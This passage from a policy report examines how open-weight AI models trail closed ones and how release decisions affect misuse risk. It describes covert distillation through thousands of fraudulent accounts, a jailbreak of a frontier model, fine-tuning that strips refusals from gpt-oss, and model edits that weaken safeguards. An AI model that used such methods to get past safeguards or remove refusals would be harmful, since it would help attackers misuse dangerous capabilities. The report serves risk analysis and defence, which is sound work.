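| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | Open | 5.8 | 148 |

If the speculative figure for GPT-5 is right, OpenAI used about 11 times as many operations for it as Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5, which came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months later. But ability does not rise at a fixed rate with computing. Grok 4 may have taken more than seven times as many operations as GPT-5, and it scored lower.

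The final training run is only part of the difference in computing spending. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai) combined. Developers spend most of their computing budget on experiments, such as testing whether a new algorithm still works at a larger scale. Some inventions, including the transformer design behind today's language models, also save more computing as training runs get bigger, so they help the richest developers most.

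A shortage of computing power makes the lag longer, and governments can influence the supply through export controls on chips. Epoch thinks the gap between American and Chinese developers is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, because American companies are building data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars each, while Chinese companies face the controls and a weaker domestic chip industry. Chinese companies can still smuggle chips or rent them abroad. The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable to build Kimi K3* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, accused Moonshot of using restricted Nvidia chips in Thailand. Schwartz reports in *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies’ Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations* that the Commerce Department is formally investigating Chinese companies' access to such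 chips. If the accusation is true, Kimi K3 is weaker evidence that a developer can approach the frontier with few chips. The controls do not slow open-weight developers in the United States.

### Falling costs

As training gets cheaper, developers with small budgets reach levels of performance that the leaders reached earlier, while the leaders move further ahead. Pilz and colleagues call these the access effect and the performance effect. Because both happen at once, a lag persists even though each ability spreads.

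A simplified calculation shows how long that lag would be if followers copied nothing. Let R be the leader's effective computing power divided by the follower's, counting both the operations each can buy and the efficiency of its algorithms. Let G be the factor by which the follower's effective computing power grows in a year. Then:

lag in years = log R / log G

At the rates Pilz and colleagues cite for chips and image-recognition algorithms, G is about 3.6 for a developer with a constant budget. A follower with a tenth of the leader's effective computing power would be 22 months behind. If both developers doubled their budgets every year, G would be 7.2 and the lag would fall to 14 months, although the leader would still have ten times the follower's effective computing power. If only the leader doubled its budget, R would reach 20 after a year, and the follower would need 28 months to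 match the leader's new level.

Leading developers have raised their spending faster than others and keep some of their algorithms secret, which lengthens the lag. Pilz and colleagues also expect the lead to shrink wherever performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a better program now gains almost nothing. The same could happen with a dangerous ability if a moderately good model is enough for an attack.

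Measured lags of four to eight months are much shorter than the calculated ones. If algorithms for language models improved at the pace measured in image recognition, they would have cut the operations needed to match GPT-5 by a factor of about 1.5 between its release and that of Kimi K2.5. That leaves a factor of about seven to explain. Language algorithms may have improved faster than image recognition algorithms, and the estimate for GPT-5 may be too high, but followers probably also saved a lot of computation by copying.

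Governments have little control over falling costs. Pilz and colleagues recommend that governments oversee the few developers with the largest budgets and prepare early to restrict any AI capability that strongly favours attackers.

### Distillation

Strictly, distillation means training a model on all the probabilities that another model assigns to possible next words. Customers of a closed model usually see only the finished text, so the recent disputes are about training on that text. Developers routinely train on their own models' outputs to make smaller and cheaper models. Anthropic complains that competitors trained on Claude's outputs in secret and against its terms of service.

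In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Some prompts asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind a finished answer, which another model could then learn to imitate. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers so it could use the grades as a training signal. Anthropic linked the accounts to the companies through internet addresses, payment methods and other traces. It caught MiniMax before the company released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

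Anthropic made much larger claims in September, which Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) sets out by company.

| Developer | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
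| Z.ai | Not accused | Over 3.4 million, June and July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Accused again |

Anthropic also said that Moonshot and DeepSeek had passed some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers. The higher numbers may mean that copying grew or that Anthropic got better at finding it. Either way, the tighter checks Anthropic announced in February had not ended the copying.

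TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* reported in February that none of the three accused companies had responded. In June Anthropic accused Alibaba in a letter to two US senators, and Alibaba did not immediately reply to a request for comment, according to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. China's Commerce Ministry rejected similar accusations by US officials as having no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). The FBI, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA have backed the general charge in an alert that named six Chinese companies, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026).

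The evidence about Kimi K3 is weaker. Kratsios claimed that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to build it. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reports that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, found K3 calling itself Claude in a significant share of its answers. Such answers suggest that Claude's text was in the training data, but they don't show how it got there or which Claude model wrote it. Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026) reports that researchers pointed to a lack of evidence and that some credited K3's technical innovations. Kratsios's claim also fits poorly with Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), in which only one case of misuse of any kind involved a model of the Fable or Mythos class. Most of the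 customer requests that Moonshot diverted went to Opus.

The exchange counts measure traffic, not how many months the copying saved. Epoch AI guesses that distillation cuts the computing power needed to reach broadly similar abilities by several times, but by less than tenfold. Developers can probably collect enough tokens, since Epoch calculates that about four billion are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1 and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. By the formula above, a threefold reduction in computing power equals about ten months of progress at G = 3.6. This estimate is rough because that rate comes mainly from image recognition.

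Distillation helps more in some subjects than in others. DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 94% on the mathematics test MATH, compared with 97% for R1, but only 62% on the science test GPQA, compared with 72% for R1. The 1.5-billion-parameter version scored 84% and 34%. Distillation may therefore help explain why open-weight models catch up on mathematics tests sooner than on unfamiliar work. Epoch says a developer that wants strong reasoning across many kinds of task probably still has to run its own reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error.

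Law and policy were slow to cover unauthorised distillation. In April, a White House memorandum, which Fudan University discusses from a Chinese perspective, asked companies and government to share information about it. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in June that export controls did not apply to it. By July the administration was distinguishing covert copying from ordinary distillation, which it called vital to open innovation, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Sharing information and checking accounts can make copying more expensive, but companies that resell access through thousands of accounts can replace the ones that Anthropic bans.

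### Whether withholding a model slows copying

Developers could lengthen the lag by keeping their strongest models to themselves or to selected customers, because outsiders cannot train on answers they cannot obtain. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* cites K3 as possible evidence. K3 did very well on general benchmarks but built no complete exploits in the tests by AISI and CAISI. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a developer that trained on Claude's answers would have collected few examples of that work. Z.ai's conduct also suggests that restricting access can slow outsiders. According to Infobae, the company first targeted Fable's cyber abilities, found its defences too hard to get past, and turned to Opus 4.6.

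Z.ai's GLM-5.3 nearly matched Anthropic's Mythos Preview at building exploits, although Mythos Preview had only a limited release. GLM-5.3 also succeeded where Opus 4.6 had always failed, so copying Opus 4.6 cannot be the whole explanation. Withholding a model probably does slow copying, especially of abilities that filters block, but a developer with enough computing power and suitable training exercises can build the same ability without the withheld model's answers.

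### DeepSeek-R1 and published methods

Followers can also catch up by copying an idea. OpenAI kept o1-preview's weights closed when it released the model on 12 September 2024, but the release showed that a model trained to work through problems at length could do much better on them. DeepSeek released R1 about four months later. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations, against a speculative 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. DeepSeek's paper explained how R1 was trained and how to pass its reasoning on to smaller models using 800,000 worked examples, so others could follow without repeating all of DeepSeek's work.

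R1 showed that a major new method could spread within months to a developer with much less computing power. Something similar had happened in 2021, when a small academic team came fairly close to matching AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months and before DeepMind had published the details. The team's program scored 80% on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2, and may have needed about half the computing.

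But people overestimated R1, which had not caught up with o1. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) combined several tests from the period into one score and found R1 about 12 points behind o1. An updated R1 closed that gap only in May 2025, 8.5 months after o1-preview. The four-month lag also starts from o1-preview's public release, and OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before.

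Investors treated R1 as a sign that developers no longer needed huge amounts of computing power. Epoch considers many claims about R1's low cost overstated, and its own estimate for o1 depends on guesses about which model OpenAI started from. DeepSeek may have relied on more than engineering. Just Security reports that OpenAI told a committee of the US Congress in 2026 that DeepSeek employees had got around OpenAI's access restrictions to collect model outputs. OpenAI is a competitor, and its accusation does not show how much the outputs helped DeepSeek.

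Published methods shorten the lag, but they also help closed developers, who can adopt DeepSeek's techniques at a larger scale. A follower also needs time to find out which details matter, and then perhaps three months for a new training run. It can save some of that time by training an existing model further, as Z.ai did. Governments can do little to stop methods from spreading, because a company that sells a new kind of model cannot hide that the approach works. Closed developers can keep the details secret for a while, though this hinders outside research somewhat.

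### Which weights developers publish

Companies have moved both toward and away from openness. Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg argued for open models in a 2024 essay, but in April 2026 the company released Muse Spark as a closed model. Alibaba publishes most of its models and keeps its strongest ones closed. The Chinese company Baidu became more open when it published the weights of ERNIE 4.5, citing DeepSeek's example.

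One company's decision to publish or withhold a model's weights can change the lag by months. On Epoch AI's index, Meta's closed Muse Spark scored 155.1. The best open-weight model on 20 April, Kimi K2.6, scored 151.6, and the lag was 153 days. Had Meta published Muse Spark's weights, the lag on that day would have been 74 days, counted from the release of Claude Opus 4.6 in February. Withholding a model's weights makes no difference if an equally good open-weight model is already available. Alibaba's closed Qwen3-Max, for example, scored slightly lower than an open-weight Qwen model from two months earlier.

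The lag also depends on when closed developers choose to release their models. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. DeepSeek-V2 matched it 14 months after its release, which was about 21 months after the end of training. They also estimate that if Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, it waited 114 days before releasing Fable. Governments can add to the wait, as the US restrictions of June 2026 did. Fortune's *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) reports that the restrictions on Mythos also covered Fable and followed a jailbreak of Fable by Amazon researchers.

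Delaying the release of a closed model makes the lag between public releases look shorter, but it may leave followers without outputs to copy, which would delay their own models. Governments can also influence open releases through funding, procurement or restrictions.

### Whether the lag will last

Cloutier and colleagues expect the gap to keep moving in cycles, in which a closed developer finds a new way to improve models and jumps ahead, then others work out what it did and catch up. They divide the history of language models into three eras and find that in each new era, open-weight models have taken about half as long to catch up as in the one before. The updated R1 took 8.5 months. In the latest era, which they date from Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, Kimi K2.6 took 4.8 months to pass that model, but GLM-5.2 took six to pass GPT-5.2. Three eras are too few for a reliable trend,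 and the catch-up time did not quite halve when measured from GPT-5.2. Their score ranks Kimi K3 above Fable 5, though they still prefer Fable for their own work.

Shayne Longpre, who studies AI policy at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, also thinks the gap is shrinking. He told Fast Company Middle East that much of the progress now comes after a model's release, when companies train it further or give it more time to work on a problem. Anyone who has the weights can do the same, but both take computing power, which is where open-weight developers are weakest.

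Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, expects open models to stay in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. He thinks open models will stay close in coding, where public code and automatic checks make training easier.

Epoch AI is the most doubtful that open-weight developers will close the gap. It concludes that a tenfold disadvantage in computing power is probably too large to overcome by copying, though a breakthrough could change this. It also expects closed developers to use their best models to speed up their research, which could widen the gap even if the ratio of spending stayed the same. Z.ai's Tang Jie has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may already be widening. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) treats Kimi K3 as a sign of how quickly an American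 lead can shrink, because it came out ten weeks after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had put China six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber abilities. K3's hacking results were weak, however, so its release is weaker evidence against his estimate than the timing suggests.

Some of this disagreement comes from asking different questions. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes how long ago the frontier was at the followers' current level from how long followers will take to reach today's frontier. Published lags measure the first, but defenders need to know the second, which depends on future chips, talent and research. Epoch's case for a lasting gap is stronger for the next two or three years, because open-weight developers have found no substitute for computing power. But defenders cannot count on that gap for any particular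 ability, because a company with a model near the frontier could publish its weights at any time.

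## Judging each open release against what is already available

A company deciding whether to publish a model's weights can consider how dangerous the model is in itself, or how much danger its release would add to what people can already do, which researchers call marginal risk. Companies that judge releases by marginal risk avoid holding back models when that would protect nobody. But if every company applies the test separately, open-weight models can become much more dangerous within a year through releases that each looked harmless.

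### How to assess marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, define marginal risk as the extent to which open models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond what closed models or older technologies, such as web search, already allow. If H(S) is the expected harm when people have a set of tools S, the marginal risk of releasing model m is:

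H(S + m) − H(S)

They proposed the approach because researchers were reaching opposite conclusions about the same models. An open language model could give accurate information about viruses that cause pandemics, for example. This is less alarming given that the information was already on the internet and two studies from 2024 found that language models did not significantly improve access to it. But in AISI's 2025 results, non-experts with frontier models were much more likely to write a feasible protocol for producing live virus than a group with only the internet.

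The assessment has six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without open models.
4. Gather evidence of what open models add to that risk, given those defences.
5. Judge how easily new or improved defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

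Kapoor and colleagues worked through two cases. In the first, attackers use open models to find software flaws automatically. Attackers already had free tools for this, such as Metasploit and programs that feed software unusual inputs until it breaks. Defenders could use the same tools and had better access to their own systems. There was no evidence at the time that criminals had succeeded in using open models this way, so the marginal risk was low.

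In the second case, people use open models to make sexual images of others without their consent. Photoshop and face-swapping programs existed before open image models, and a Telegram bot had already made over 100,000 sexualised images of women. But open image models made this much easier for people without technical skill. Users could train the models to depict a particular person and run them on a phone. Kapoor and colleagues found considerable marginal risk and no easy defence.

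The cybersecurity conclusion explicitly assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, that they would invest in using them, and that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. That balance has looked less secure since autumn 2026, when GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each. A finding of low marginal risk therefore has to be checked again as models improve.

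Kapoor and colleagues also applied the six steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. They concluded that those six studies did not by themselves establish an increase in risk, but they did not conclude that the studies were wrong or show that the increase was small. In November 2026, Tse and colleagues wrote that most evaluations still did not compare open-weight models systematically with existing tools.

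A completed assessment doesn't settle whether to release a model. Kapoor and colleagues note that it leaves out the benefits of releasing the model and the downsides of withholding it, and that it cannot cover kinds of misuse nobody has thought of.

### When withholding a model protects nobody

Suppose a company has a model that helps criminals break into networks, and an equally capable model is already available to download. Withholding the new model would not reduce what the criminals can do, but it would deprive researchers, small companies and defenders of a tool they would have used. In the formula above, S already contains an equivalent of m, so the marginal risk is zero.

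Supporters of open models apply similar reasoning to government bans, arguing that bad people will get open-weight models anyway and good people can use them for defence. Astral Codex Ten reports that Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Meta and over a hundred other companies signed an open letter supporting this position in July 2026. Anthropic did not sign, and said it supported open-weight models "that don't have dangerous capabilities", a criterion that depends on the model itself, regardless of what else people can download.

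The argument is very strong if an equivalent model really exists, but test scores alone cannot establish that. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI researchers, points out that two models with the same scores may differ in how easy they are to run or train further, and in how often they make things up. For example, a new model that matches an old one but fits on a single graphics card lets amateurs run a model of that ability themselves, which they could not do before.

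The equivalent also has to be available already. A company that expects a rival to publish a similar model in three months still gives attackers three extra months of access by releasing its own now. If an available model causes harm at a rate of h per month and the rival follows L months later, the marginal risk is about h × L. This may be small, but three months can decide whether defenders who are replacing their software finish in time.

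### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues at the company tried to make the model as dangerous as they could, using a method they call malicious fine-tuning. Developers of earlier open-weight models had usually reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests, but refusal rates are weak evidence of what a model can do once someone has removed the refusals.

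They imagined an attacker with expert staff, good training software and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but without the means to build a model like gpt-oss from nothing. They then did what this attacker might do to the larger version, gpt-oss-120b:

- They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused. It kept its general abilities.
- For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and to solve laboratory problems. Some of the practice material consisted of real protocols into which another model had inserted errors for gpt-oss to find.
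- For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking puzzles with a command line and web access, and blocked websites that contained the solutions.

They compared the results with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3. For biology, they used a version of o3 without refusals, to approximate what attackers could get by jailbreaking it or splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking questions. For hacking, they used the ordinary o3 because it refused only 0.7% of the time.

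| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical laboratory knowledge | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding mistakes in protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long answers about creating biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better than all three |
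| Four biology tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, on average | Similar | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing |
| Professional hacking puzzles | Worse | Not compared |
| Simulated networks, without hints | Both failed every time | Not compared |

The hacking training helped very little. The model usually failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly, using tools incorrectly or giving up too soon on a promising approach. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75% of them. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching public code for flaws, but doing so on a live network would probably attract attention.

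OpenAI cited two findings to support publishing the weights. Fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally weaker than o3, which OpenAI had already rated below its High risk level, so the model did not seem very dangerous in absolute terms. It was also only slightly better at biology than models anyone could download, so it added little to what was already available. Wallace and colleagues say they relied more on the comparison with existing technology than in previous OpenAI releases because a developer can do so little after publishing weights.

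The study probably overstates how much gpt-oss added, because the rival open-weight models might have closed some of the gap if the researchers had given them the same training. It may understate how dangerous gpt-oss could become, since the training sets were small and the tools simple. The result least favorable to OpenAI's case is that gpt-oss, even without the extra training, was clearly better than the other open-weight models at the troubleshooting test. Experts with doctorates wrote that test from laboratory procedures they had used themselves and that are not online, so the models are unlikely to have seen the answers in training.

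Wallace and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was small. They warned that developers should also consider absolute risk, because a series of open-weight releases could gradually reach High or Critical levels even if no single release were a clear step up.

### The ratchet effect

The warning is easy to put into numbers. Suppose developers agree that a new open-weight model may be up to 10% more capable than the best one already available. If the best model starts at a level of 1, the highest level the rule allows after n releases is:

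1.1ⁿ

If each open release may be at most 10% better than what is already available, seven releases can raise the level to 1.95 times where it started, even if every developer follows the rule. This ratchet effect occurs because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so the permitted level can rise but never falls. A stricter limit only slows the rise, and at 5% the level can still double by the fifteenth release. At a looser limit of 20%, it can double by the fourth.

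Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek published seven strong open-weight models in about seven months, from early April to early November 2026. The improvement from one release to the next could also be larger than 10%. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored a third higher than GLM-5.2, the earlier open-weight model in the same comparison.

Even a rule that forbids any improvement might not stop small gains from adding up, because tests are imprecise. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro 460 points behind GPT-5.5, with a margin of error of 28 points on each score. If the errors are independent, testers cannot reliably distinguish models less than about 40 points apart, a gap that corresponds to 26% better odds of solving a task. A developer could release a model 39 points better than the last and report no significant difference. Twelve such releases would cover the gap between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5.

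Part of the trouble comes from measuring ability instead of harm. Marginal risks, if measured correctly, add up to the total. Writing Hₙ for the expected harm after n releases:

(H₁ − H₀) + (H₂ − H₁) + … + (H₇ − H₆) = H₇ − H₀

The small increases add up, but the total goes unnoticed because people treat each one as too small to matter. Harm may also not rise evenly with ability. Suppose amateurs cannot carry out a certain attack until a model reaches a level of 1.9, and the seventh release is the first to pass it. That release scores 10% higher than the one before it, as each of the previous six did, but it accounts for nearly all the new harm. A developer who knew that level would see that the seventh release carried a large marginal risk. In practice, developers do not know it and use test scores as a substitute.

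### Which baseline to use

The result of a marginal-risk assessment depends heavily on what the assessor compares the model with. Kapoor and colleagues allow comparison with existing technology, closed models or another reference point, as long as the assessor states which. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, also describes closed models and pre-existing technologies as possible baselines. Kimi K3, which the British and American institutes tested just before its planned release in July 2026, shows how much the result can vary with the baseline.

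| Baseline | Evidence on Kimi K3 | Apparent marginal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight model | K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24% | Moderate |
| Any model, including closed ones | The best closed models took full control in about half of the tasks, K3 in none | None |
| No AI | K3 once completed a simulated 32-step intrusion with no human help | Large |

Comparing a new release with the best available open-weight model comes closest to describing what changes for an attacker who wants to run a model privately. This baseline also produces the ratchet, because it moves up with every release.

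Comparing an open release with any available model, including closed ones, allows much faster growth. Once a closed model with a dangerous ability is on sale, an open-weight model with the same ability adds nothing by this standard, so the standard gives its developer no reason to wait. In the earlier water company example, a finding published on 1 May gave the companies five months before criminals could use an open-weight equivalent. Suppose instead that the closed model goes on sale on 1 May, and a rival with an equal model ready publishes its weights the next day, pointing out that the ability is already on the market. If criminals again need a month to put it to work, the companies have about one month after the closed release, which was supposed to be their warning, to do six months of work.

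This baseline matters only to developers that can build such a model, including companies that have kept strong models closed. When Meta launched Muse Spark in April 2026, it could have used this baseline to justify publishing the weights, since Claude Opus 4.6 had reached at least the same general level in February.

The comparison also leaves out the safeguards on closed models. Kapoor and colleagues warn against the opposite mistake of assuming closed models are safe, since attackers do get past their safeguards. A fair assessment would therefore compare the open-weight model with what attackers can get from the closed one despite its safeguards. Counting a model that only selected customers can use, such as Mythos Preview, as already available exaggerates what most attackers have.

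Tse and colleagues' framework for open-weight developers, written jointly with Z.ai, bases the strictness of precautions on how a release compares with the closed frontier. It reserves the most intensive testing, outside audits and continuous monitoring for open-weight models that exceed that frontier. GLM-5.3 was at least four months behind in cybersecurity when it came out, so its hacking ability would not have triggered these measures. Tse and colleagues recognise that a comparison on release day is a poor guide to later harm, because users can train the model further. They propose "delta evaluation triggers", presumably conditions under which someone would have to test the model again, though its weights would already be public.

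The no-AI baseline does not move, so nobody can use earlier releases to hide a gradual increase in risk. AISI used a version of it when it compared people with AI models to people with only the internet. The baseline works well for measuring how dangerous the situation has become, but as a rule for releases it would stop a company from publishing a model even if thousands of people had already downloaded an equivalent.

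### Safety policies that depend on competitors

Developers of closed models also compare themselves with their rivals. In April 2025, OpenAI said that it might adjust its safety requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to do four things first:

- confirm that the risk landscape had really changed
- acknowledge the adjustment publicly
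- check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- keep its own safeguards at a more protective level

Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when OpenAI announced it. The conditions limit what the company could do, but outsiders could easily check only the public acknowledgement. The test of overall risk has the same weakness as marginal risk assessments in general, because several adjustments could each increase risk slightly and together increase it a lot. None of the four conditions limits the total.

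The clause could easily apply to open-weight releases. An open-weight model that reached OpenAI's High level would count as a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, because users can remove whatever safeguards it has. Combined with the any-model baseline, the clause could create a circle in which an open-weight developer publishes a dangerous model because a closed one already has the same ability, and the closed developer then loosens its safeguards because the open-weight model is available.

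OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that its Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that in August the company was rewriting the framework after the Hugging Face break-in and its findings about Astra, so the clause may change.

Anthropic has gone further in making its promises depend on other companies. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. Even then, Anthropic had warned that it might loosen its requirements if other leading developers did not keep to similar ones. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version that took effect in July 2026, separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it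 recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot promise to follow the industry recommendations on its own. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the careful one would lose the chance to do safety research.

Anthropic still plans to keep its existing protections against the use of its models for chemical and biological weapons, whatever its rivals do. The largest change is that if Anthropic has a model that can automate AI research, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is under control. This commitment ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all competitors with such models have strong precautions, Anthropic commits to matching them. It says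 it would strongly consider a pause in other situations.

The policy includes some protection against a ratchet. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the company's own contribution is small. If it considers the industry-wide risk high and relies on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must explain how its models and precautions compare with its competitors', what the benefits are, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must all approve the risk assessment. These rules make the reasoning easier to see, but Anthropic does not set a total level of risk above which it would reject marginal-risk arguments.

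GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes another reason the company gave for the change. Reaching a capability threshold under the old policy could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that it had reached one. Anyone who relies on such declarations for early warning may get more honest findings under a softer policy, though the policy may also require less action in response. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, criticises the company for giving up its commitment not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous.

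Outsiders may learn little about how a company compares a new release with existing models. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) report in *Beyond the Binary* that Meta published the weights of Llama 4 without a public assessment against its own safety framework, which did not commit it to publishing one. They also contrast Anthropic, which treated Claude Opus 4 as possibly helpful for making weapons such as biological ones, with DeepSeek, which published an updated R1 that scored higher than Opus 4 on an index of general ability. They concede that a general score does not measure weapons risk, so the example does not prove that R1 was as dangerous as Opus 4. But it shows that two companies can handle models of similar general ability very differently, with no common standard for judging which is right.

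### Possible repairs

Assessors could instead keep the baseline fixed by choosing a date and comparing every later model with the tools that existed then. Anthropic does something like this in its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the threshold if it lets a well-funded team do without a world-leading specialist whom the team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic's example of "otherwise" is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Measured against a fixed baseline, the seventh model in the earlier calculation is 95% better, not 10%.

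Another option is a cumulative limit, under which developers could make small improvements on each other's models until the total reached, say, 50% above the level on an agreed date. In the same calculation, four releases would fit within the limit and the fifth would exceed it. This would stop the ratchet, but the fifth company would bear the whole burden of the increases by the four before it. Developers would also have a reason to publish early, before others had used up the allowance.

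A shared threshold avoids that problem by setting one level of dangerous ability above which no developer publishes weights. Özcan and colleagues want government AI safety institutes to develop such thresholds, and tests for them, as a basis for tiered release rules. Anthropic favours having third parties decide which developers must submit risk analyses and whether those analyses are good enough. It also favours countries aligning their standards.

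People who favour marginal risk have a good reply to all three. Suppose the limit is 1.5 and a developer outside the agreement publishes a model at 1.61. A fixed baseline would still require a second developer to withhold an equal model, even though this would protect nobody, as in the case of the two hacking models. The limits also bind only companies that accept them, and the developers of the strongest open-weight models are spread across countries that may not agree on common rules. Z.ai helped write a risk framework, which suggests some interest in common rules, but that framework measures releases against the closed frontier.

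The reply is weaker before anyone has published a model above the limit, because a developer that holds back then protects people until the next willing developer catches up. As an indication of scale, Meta's decision not to publish Muse Spark's weights, whatever its reasons, lengthened the lag on Epoch AI's index by about two and a half months in April 2026. A strict limit can therefore give defenders extra weeks or months when it applies to a developer at the front of the open-weight field, but no extra time when the developer is only matching a published model.

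## Ways to delay open releases or make them safer

A developer can publish a model's weights later or try to make the model hard for attackers to misuse. Recent delays have lasted about two weeks. The most durable technical safeguard so far is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, but in tests anyone with that material could restore the missing knowledge for less than $100 of computing.

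### Testing before release

A developer can test a model for dangerous abilities while the weights are still private, and keep them private if the results exceed an agreed threshold. The tests have to cover modified versions that other people could make, as well as the version the developer would publish. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported tests with hostile fine-tuning before release.

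Besides fine-tuning a model, users can merge it with another model, delete some of its connections or store its weights with less precision, and researchers have found that such changes can weaken safeguards. Testing every attack with every setting would cost too much, and nobody knows yet which few tests would be enough. A developer's testing therefore gives only a lower bound on what a determined attacker could get the model to do.

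OpenAI postponed gpt-oss in July 2025 for more testing and released it in August. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel point out in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that DeepSeek and Alibaba released similarly capable models within weeks without presenting comparable tests. Outsiders learned more about gpt-oss from OpenAI's extra testing, but the testing could not delay other companies' releases.

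Governments could do some of the testing. Leicht and Phillips-Robins want CAISI to expand its team and develop open-model tests that assume users will remove the safeguards. Without such tests, they warn, security agencies could easily persuade politicians that a ban is the only answer to an alarming release. They also expect few very capable models to pass. Officials can approve a closed model partly because of its safeguards, but they would have to judge an open-weight model as if it had none.

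### Staged and tiered release

Some Chinese developers already release their models in stages, first offering a model through their own service and later publishing the weights. Moonshot planned an interval of 11 days for Kimi K3 and left 12 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, while Z.ai held back GLM-5.3 for about two weeks for safety testing. During that time the developer can watch how people use the model, improve its safeguards or cancel the release of the weights. AISI and CAISI published their first assessment of Kimi K3 in the interval before its planned release. Two weeks may be long enough to patch a browser but is probably too short to replace a power plant's control system.

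The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, has proposed a more demanding system, in which the conditions for release depend on how dangerous a model is. Özcan and colleagues would leave most models open to everyone. If a model crossed a safety threshold but had clear scientific benefits, only vetted researchers could download its weights. Other users might work with it in a sandbox, where they could run experiments without copying the weights. Some models might be too dangerous for any form of open release.

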